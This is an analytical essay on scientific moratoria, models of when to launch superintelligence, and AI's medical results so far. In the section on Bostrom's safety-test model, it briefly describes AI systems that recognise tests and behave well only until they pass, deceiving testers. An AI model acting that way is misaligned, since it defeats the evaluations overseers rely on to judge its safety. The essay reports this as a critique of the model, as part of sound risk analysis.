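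The FDA paused American trials of pig tissue in October 1997 until companies could test their patients for the viruses. Some companies needed only a few months to do this. Australia stopped trials for five years. Kurzweil also mentions that an international body of transplant surgeons placed a moratorium on whole organs. He feared that it would slow the arrival of organs for the millions who die each year of heart, kidney and liver disease.

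Pig organs could have saved very few of those people at the time. The human immune system destroys an ordinary pig organ within minutes or hours. In the early 2000s, scientists first bred pigs without the sugar that is mainly responsible for this reaction, and only the gene-editing tools of the 2010s made it practical to change many pig genes at once. Fear of viruses may have discouraged some investors, but during the official halts nobody had a pig organ that would last in a human.

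In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man a pig heart with ten genetic changes, and he lived for two months. They later found that the heart carried a pig virus that screening had missed. The virus may have contributed to his death, but it did not spread to anyone else and was not the kind that had prompted the halts. A pig kidney that a man received in Boston in January 2025 worked for 271 days, a record at the time. That year the FDA allowed two companies to start formal trials of pig kidneys. One of the companies is United Therapeutics, whose founder, Martine Rothblatt, had proposed replacing the surgeons' moratorium with guidelines and regulations, according to Kurzweil.

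### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the new viruses would escape or somebody would copy them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

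In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US government imposed its own pause. It stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. This halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten, including some that aimed to infect mice with MERS to test treatments. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each proposal.

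*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) argues that the history of the recombinant DNA rules shows that scientists can regulate themselves, although the pause and the accidents seem to suggest otherwise.

The danger of a laboratory escape is better documented than the hazard discussed at Asilomar was. In 2004 SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected nine people and killed one. Many virologists also suspect that the 1977 flu pandemic began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It is much harder to tell whether the US funding pause made anyone safer. The pause did not cover research funded by companies or other governments, and its definition of the research it did cover was open to dispute. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a bat coronavirus project it was funding, part of which took place in Wuhan. Scientists and intelligence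 agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a stricter policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. The order covered many more pathogens than the 2014 pause, and that summer NIH suspended dozens of projects, reportedly including some on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. A definition that broad can delay work on treatments without making a pandemic less likely.

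### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists had been trying to create mirror cells themselves. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it. The scientists asked researchers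 to stop working towards mirror bacteria, and funders to stop paying for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

This is fine-grained relinquishment, because the group did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which could therefore serve as long-lasting drugs. At meetings in 2025, including one for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, participants widely supported not creating the bacteria but agreed much less about which earlier steps to forbid. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a copy of the cell's machinery for making proteins. It could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

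Some chemists object that restricting such tools now would hold back real medicines because of a speculative danger, since a living mirror cell is still so far off. Other critics doubt that a mirror bacterium could spread, since most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Those who gave the warning reply that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Settling this by experiment would require making the organism or something close to it.

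Giving up the bacterium itself would sacrifice very little, because no patient is waiting for it. A ban on it therefore meets Gardiner's condition for avoiding the worst outcome much better than most proposals do. The harm from delay will depend on what else scientists forbid, and above all on whether they forbid the ribosome.

### How far the cases support Kurzweil

Kurzweil's view that narrow, temporary pauses can work fits Asilomar and the FDA's brief halts. But a pause meant to be temporary can last for years. In 1974 Congress suspended research on living fetuses outside or about to leave the womb until a commission reported, which was due to take four months. The commission then recommended that an ethics board review the difficult cases, including in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The government let the board lapse in 1980, so nobody could approve the research. Cook-Deegan says this turned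 the pause into a ban on federal funding, and that people sometimes use "moratorium" for a ban they don't want to call a ban. Congress lifted the restrictions in 1993 and imposed new ones within three years.

The difference may depend on who wants the work to resume. At Asilomar, the researchers who had stopped were impatient to resume and had set a date for deciding. In the dispute over fetal research, many of the people in charge preferred to keep the pause in place.

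Kurzweil's claim that broad bans cannot work is harder to test, because none of these halts tried to stop an entire field everywhere. The closest case is the government's refusal to fund IVF research, which continued in private clinics. A congressional office concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing the work. That supports Kurzweil's warning that a ban can push research beyond oversight, although the people doing this research were fertility doctors, not terrorists. Cline's trip abroad also supports him, as does the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who created gene-edited babies in 2018, when most researchers thought it far too early, and was imprisoned for it.

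The record of past pauses probably makes them look easier than they would be for a profitable technology, because scientists are more likely to agree to a pause when few laboratories are involved and little money is at stake. The outcome of a pause is also ambiguous. If no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger.

Events after the rules were relaxed can help separate these explanations. Biologists later did many of the once-restricted DNA experiments in ordinary laboratories, and the feared epidemics did not appear, which is good evidence that most of the danger was imaginary. No one has run a comparable test with highly contagious bird flu, and it would be reckless to do so. These cases show that scientists can stop for a few months without losing much, but they are too few and too unusual to show how likely the next pause is to work or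 be needed.

### Technologies that people held back

Kurzweil also thought that nobody could stop nanotechnology or strong AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected examples of technologies that were abandoned or delayed even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) presents his argument. Elsewhere, Maas has counted about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis.

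Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. For centuries the English neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

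Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were. That is plausible, but Maas's examples probably include some technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries may explain it just as well, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Abandoning a technology counts as restraint only if it would have worked and somebody wanted it, and Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate.

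The list refutes the claim that people never turn down a powerful technology, but it offers less support for giving up AI. Maas says that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and that these conditions are weak or absent for AI. Like Joy's precedents, many of his examples are weapons with no medical use, such as a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller once planned.

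### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that regulators waste money and lives on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. The European Environment Agency had published a collection of cases in which governments ignored early warnings, and it had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake without receiving any suitable ones. For a second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and concluded that only four really were:

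| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Some of the hazards that critics list as false alarms were real, including acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. A critic's list of needless scares is therefore worth checking before it is repeated.

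Two of the four genuine false alarms involved regulatory restrictions. From 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to matter in humans. From the late 1960s the FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for well over a decade, although reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat.

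In the other two cases officials did too much. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned as badly as before. In 1976, after a new swine flu infected soldiers at an army base and killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease and six deaths had been reported, and the flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the flu returned. Waiting would have been more cautious and would also have saved lives.

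The four false alarms among the 88 cases don't show how often precaution goes wrong, because the cases come from critics' complaints, most of them in a handful of books and articles, and nobody knows how well they represent the many restrictions that governments have imposed. The count also depends on the definition Hansen and Tickner use, which calls an alarm false only if regulators acted on it and scientists are now at least 67 percent confident that the danger did not exist. Without that confidence the case stays unsettled, as GM organisms do on their list. Of the 32 cases they consider settled, one in eight was a false alarm. If regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and half of those dangers proved imaginary, false alarms would make up 20 of 64 cases, or nearly one in three.

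In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for labelling highly uncertain risks as real. He says some of its verdicts rested on regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or on statistical links that might not be causal. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

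They also leave out harm from alarms that never led to a rule. After a small study in 1998 wrongly suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

The main limitation of Hansen and Tickner's review is that they judge whether a danger was real, while Kurzweil and More ask whether restraint did more harm than good. A restriction can fail that test even when the danger exists. Hansen and Tickner set nuclear power aside because people who dismissed its critics had ignored radioactive waste and high costs and underestimated accidents. But even if accidents and waste are real dangers, closing the plants can kill more people than running them, as Jarvis and colleagues' estimates of deaths from coal pollution in Germany suggest.

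## Models of when to launch advanced AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, call for a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. US legislators introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026.

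No past moratorium is similar enough to such a ban to show how many lives it would save or lose, so philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of the decision. The models show how much delay a given level of danger would justify and which assumptions most affect the answer, but they can't show how dangerous AI is.

### From astronomical waste to surgery

In an influential 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile in theory if it lowers existential risk, because the future could contain vastly more people than the present. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, the same as the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of extinction. On this reckoning, deaths during an ordinary pause hardly affect the result.

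More than 20 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered the question on the person-affecting view, which counts only the people already alive. On that view, their deaths during a delay are the main consideration. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because the player would be safe if he put the gun down.

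The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence with the right goals would find ways to reverse ageing, so that everyone's chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

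**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%**

The threshold is much lower if the medical benefits are more modest. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life also improved so much that each of those 60 years was worth two of today's, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

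These figures are less useful than they look, because AI could also be launched later, rather than now or never. A patient who would accept a very dangerous operation over none would still wait a year if the surgeon were improving quickly.

### How long to wait

In the second version, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

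**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which research shrinks the risk. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but it also gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first effect is larger. The rule gives these results:

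| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

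Very slow progress on safety favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours it because the work is soon done. The waits are longest when progress is moderate. The risk remaining at launch, shown in the second column, is more alarming than the waits. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people following the rule would launch while there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone will die.

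Bostrom then adds several refinements. Take a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, for which the basic model gives a wait of eight months. His formulas change that as follows, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none |
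| People are mildly averse to gambling with their lives | about 1 year |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since people want the better life to start soon. Bostrom takes his estimates of risk aversion from studies of how people value extra years of life.

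Raising the 1,400-year figure, which may seem the most arbitrary part of the model, hardly changes the timing. Even a million years would shorten the eight-month wait by only a few months, because a person who dies while waiting and a person who dies in a failed launch both lose the extra years. But if success added only 20 years of life, the best wait in the same example would be almost 11 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence doing far more than curing a few diseases, and on how soon its cures would reach people.

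### How many people die during a delay

The model overstates the harm of short delays. To give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year, starting now, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of humanity. Both rates are consistent with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. A constant death rate places many of those deaths too early, during the delay.

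The rule for when to launch depends on the death rate during the wait, so the correction is easy to make. With a starting risk of 20 percent, it gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 9.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 10.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

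The longest waits in the last column are too long by a year or so, because the people alive today will be older by then and more of them will die each year. The correction matters less once the model includes discounting and a better life after launch. With those assumptions and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, it changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about two years. If the risk starts at only 5 percent and falls at that rate, launching immediately remains best even in the basic model. But for moderate risks, much of the model's case for launching early comes from counting about three times too many deaths.

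A simpler argument against delay uses the actual number of deaths. Suppose AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then save an average of 1 percent of humanity, or about 82 million people. But about 680 million people would die during those ten years, and if advanced AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lose far more lives than it saved. By this count, a pause breaks even only if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points per year.

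The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AI would prevent every death, including deaths from old age, as soon as it arrived. If AI would prevent only a quarter of them, each year of the pause would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.2 percentage points to break even. The comparison also treats all deaths alike, which makes sense if everyone who survives becomes young again. If treatments only add a few years at the end of life, a catastrophe that also kills children destroys many more years of life per death than a delay does.

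### A short pause at the end

A pause is worth more at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety before anyone has a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can study only weaker ones. Once the system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several slower years, and then very little improvement.

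The rule for when to launch leads to a short pause because waiting is worthwhile only while research is reducing the risk fast enough. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 1 percent. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, even a 30 percent risk doesn't justify waiting, at least at the death rate he uses. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It can make sense to speed up the earlier work to reach the productive stage sooner, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years.

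Bostrom assumes the sequence of fast and slow stages rather than measuring it, though it is plausible that researchers would learn fastest from the system itself. If they could make equally good progress on existing systems, there would be no reason to hurry towards more dangerous ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another paper on how to pace AI, treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain. The risk is also hard to measure, so it is hard to tell whether research is reducing it by 5 percent a year or by 50.

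Bostrom also models safety tests. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time, so repeated passes justify an early launch and repeated failures justify waiting. A policy of responding to the results is better than fixing a date in advance. But a system that recognises a test might behave well only until it has passed. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström cites growing evidence that present systems are beginning to show this kind of awareness. If they can deceive testers in this way, a long run of passes is much weaker evidence of safety than in Bostrom's model.

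### How a pause can backfire

The models treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. Bostrom warns that a real pause, or even a campaign for one, could go wrong in more than a dozen ways:

- **It comes at the wrong time.** An early pause may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. Warnings that no catastrophe follows may discredit the people who gave them.
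- **The work moves.** Research may continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military programmes exempt from the rules.
- **Progress accumulates.** If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends, and society will have had less practice in living with weaker systems.
- **Enforcement does harm.** Governments may build a control apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian, accuse one another of cheating, or impose paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the danger.
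- **It never ends.** A brief moratorium may harden into a permanent ban.

Kurzweil had already raised several of these objections. The pause in fetal research became a long ban, but the halt before Asilomar ended on time. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, though he mentions that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money for safety research. A race can also lead to secrecy, military control and conflict between countries, so a fair comparison would need a similar list of risks for continuing without a pause.

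He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But by his own account the leaders are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but would be more likely to outlast its purpose. An international ban with good inspections would leave fewer places to evade it, and for that reason would be the most likely to become permanent. He sees more promise in a limited deal for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres are idle.

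### Is faster growth worth the risk?

Economists have considered income as well as health. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a constant yearly risk of ending humanity. Society chooses how long to use it. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra income, so at some point they should stop using the AI. That point comes when the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the first ratio is now about six.

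With a risk of 1 percent a year, people should continue until the ratio reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, so that even infinite wealth brings only limited satisfaction, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction. With a risk of 2 percent a year, they should never start. Jones says he made up these risks for illustration.

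His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI, and allows for longer lives. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as income rises. When γ is 1, every doubling of income is worth the same.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
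|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Jones thinks the last two rows are more realistic. In those rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. He assumes that halving it would raise the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, because the gamble puts life itself at stake. As in Bostrom's model, medical benefits account for almost all of the willingness to take large risks.

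In this model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. The 91 percent figure depends on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster for ever once fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

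This model leaves out safety research, and Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. Its original results missed some of the best solutions because of a coding error, and a correction in August 2025 found that pausing is worthwhile in some cases. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) studied spending on safety instead. In most of the cases it considered, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations count for nothing, so a person-affecting view does not have to lead to haste.

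### Can speed make the world safer?

The models so far assume that stopping development carries no risk beyond ordinary deaths. Trammell and Aschenbrenner question this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Nuclear weapons and biotechnology already exist, so a world that stopped developing would face their dangers every year, and one of them would probably destroy it eventually. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous period to reach a safer one, doing so quickly reduces the total risk.

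They also give a reason why danger may rise with technology for a while and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. Richer people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In one illustration, technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the annual chance of an existential catastrophe is now 0.1 percent, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines. In this scenario, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

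The gain is small and requires every technology to advance together. If dangerous technologies speed up while protective ones do not, the total risk can rise. The illustration also assumes a government that sets sensible safety rules as the danger grows, an assumption that poorly fits a race between companies to build AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up can increase risk if policy is bad enough.

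Their result is also much weaker for dangers that come from introducing new technology rather than from living with existing technology. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, faster progress makes the disasters happen sooner without changing how many there are. Launching advanced AI, as in Bostrom's model, carries this kind of risk, and if safety research takes time, launching sooner is more dangerous. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but it does not show that any particular AI system should arrive sooner.

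### Future generations and the 97 percent

Many of Bostrom's critics object more to his decision to count only people alive today than to his mathematics. That decision greatly affects the best launch date. A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, instead maximises humanity's chance of survival. Its launch rule is almost the same, but uses the yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of the yearly death rate. If that risk is 0.1 percent, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

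Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait. In the same basic model, people who would sacrifice a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of everyone born later would wait nearly 11 years before launch, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

Most people would find a treatment monstrous if it let 3 percent of people live for 1,400 years but was certain to kill the other 97 percent. In the simplest model, this treatment is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, because each person's chances are the same. Anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the treatment could have children. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the two kinds of risk alike, and that many people would not.

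Bostrom has replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that he did not mean it to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations that the first leaves out. He also thinks that killing people at random might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers matched. His point about the simplest model is fair, although his paper puts the model's risk limits under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", and his second model can still support launching at a 69 percent risk if research lowers that risk by only 1 percent a year. His moral distinction is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it knows might kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress.

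Bostrom says that the person-affecting view is only one part of a more complicated ethics, but that it is worth studying separately. He points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant descendants. Critics reply that governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

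Some utilitarians who favour faster AI also challenge the argument from future generations by arguing that an AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation. If the members of that civilisation had conscious experiences, the future could be as valuable as one with humans in it. Human extinction would then be a disaster for the people who died but would not destroy the value of the future, so the interests of people alive today would again be decisive. This argument depends on AI systems being conscious and having lives worth living, and nobody knows whether they would. People may also reasonably care whether humanity continues, as they care about their own families, without believing that other minds matter less.

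Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out people's actual preferences. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, many people may disagree with what counts as a good bargain in the model. Bostrom's paper also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, though he does not insist on unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

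Häggström also thinks Bostrom can easily deflect criticism by defending his conclusions as mere calculations, while others use them to justify haste. Bostrom does say that the analysis supports no particular policy, but he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical summary, which a reader could easily take as advice.

The models also assume that death is the worst possible outcome and that superintelligence is the only route to much longer lives. Some critics fear that a few people will use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Others think ordinary medicine, helped by narrower AI, might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would justify a longer wait. If the death rate from ageing were about to fall by 90 percent, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a 10-year delay does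 now.

### Who bears the delay and who bears the risk

Old and young people can have sharply conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average doesn't show. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch under the basic rule, while a healthy 25-year-old should want to wait about 20 years. A 25-year-old American man has only about a 4 percent chance of dying before he is 45, and by then the launch risk would have fallen to about 2.4 percent.

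Bostrom argues that sick and poor people also have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Many policymakers give extra weight to the worst-off, and doing so here would bring the best date forward. One could object that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, while a failed launch would deprive a child of one. He replies that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Even very ill people may therefore value their remaining time highly, which supports his claim that long life stays valuable but also suggests that many of them would be reluctant to risk it.

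People also care about others. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He also worries that if the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, each new group may postpone the launch again while the sick of each generation die.

All these comparisons assume that a successful launch would help everyone. If new treatments cost as much as today's gene therapies, the poor would face the same danger from the launch as everyone else but might wait a long time for treatment.

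## What AI has done for medicine so far, and what slows it

Medical benefits are the main reason to accept risk in Bostrom's and Jones's models, but both of them assumed those benefits rather than measuring them. The benefits so far are real but modest. By late 2026, researchers had tested AI in hospitals and screening clinics, and companies had taken a few medicines designed with AI into large trials.

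### AI in the clinic

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of this work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with a commercial AI program, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

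The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, published in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers set out to show only that AI support was no worse than two radiologists, and they succeeded. The difference, which AusDoc's headline calls a 12 percent cut, amounts to about 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women and could easily be due to chance.

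Other benefits were clearer. AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers without raising the rate of false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. Finding cancer early often helps, but some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and these results do not show whether fewer women died. The most certain benefit is the time saved, which a country with too few radiologists could use to screen more women.

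In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported on a hospital trial in Taiwan that measured deaths. An AI system read the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of nearly 16,000 patients. For about half of them, the system alerted doctors when it classified a patient as high-risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of all patients in that half had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That is about one death prevented for every 140 patients, though given the statistical uncertainty, the benefit could be much larger or almost zero.

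### Medicines designed with AI

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, phase II tests whether the drug helps patients, and phase III checks this in a larger group.

Rentosertib is among the most advanced drugs for which AI chose both the target in the body and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Getting from finding the target to a drug candidate ready for final laboratory and animal tests took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years.

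In a phase IIa trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising because existing drugs for the disease only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced a phase III trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year, so there can't be results before the second half of 2027.

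Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS' Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* describes it as designed with AI. Takeda, which bought the drug, says about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks in phase III. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval would be an important success for AI in chemistry, but it would add little to estimates of lives saved, because psoriasis rarely kills. The rival pill it beat acts on the same enzyme, so AI helped produce a better molecule rather than a new understanding of the disease.

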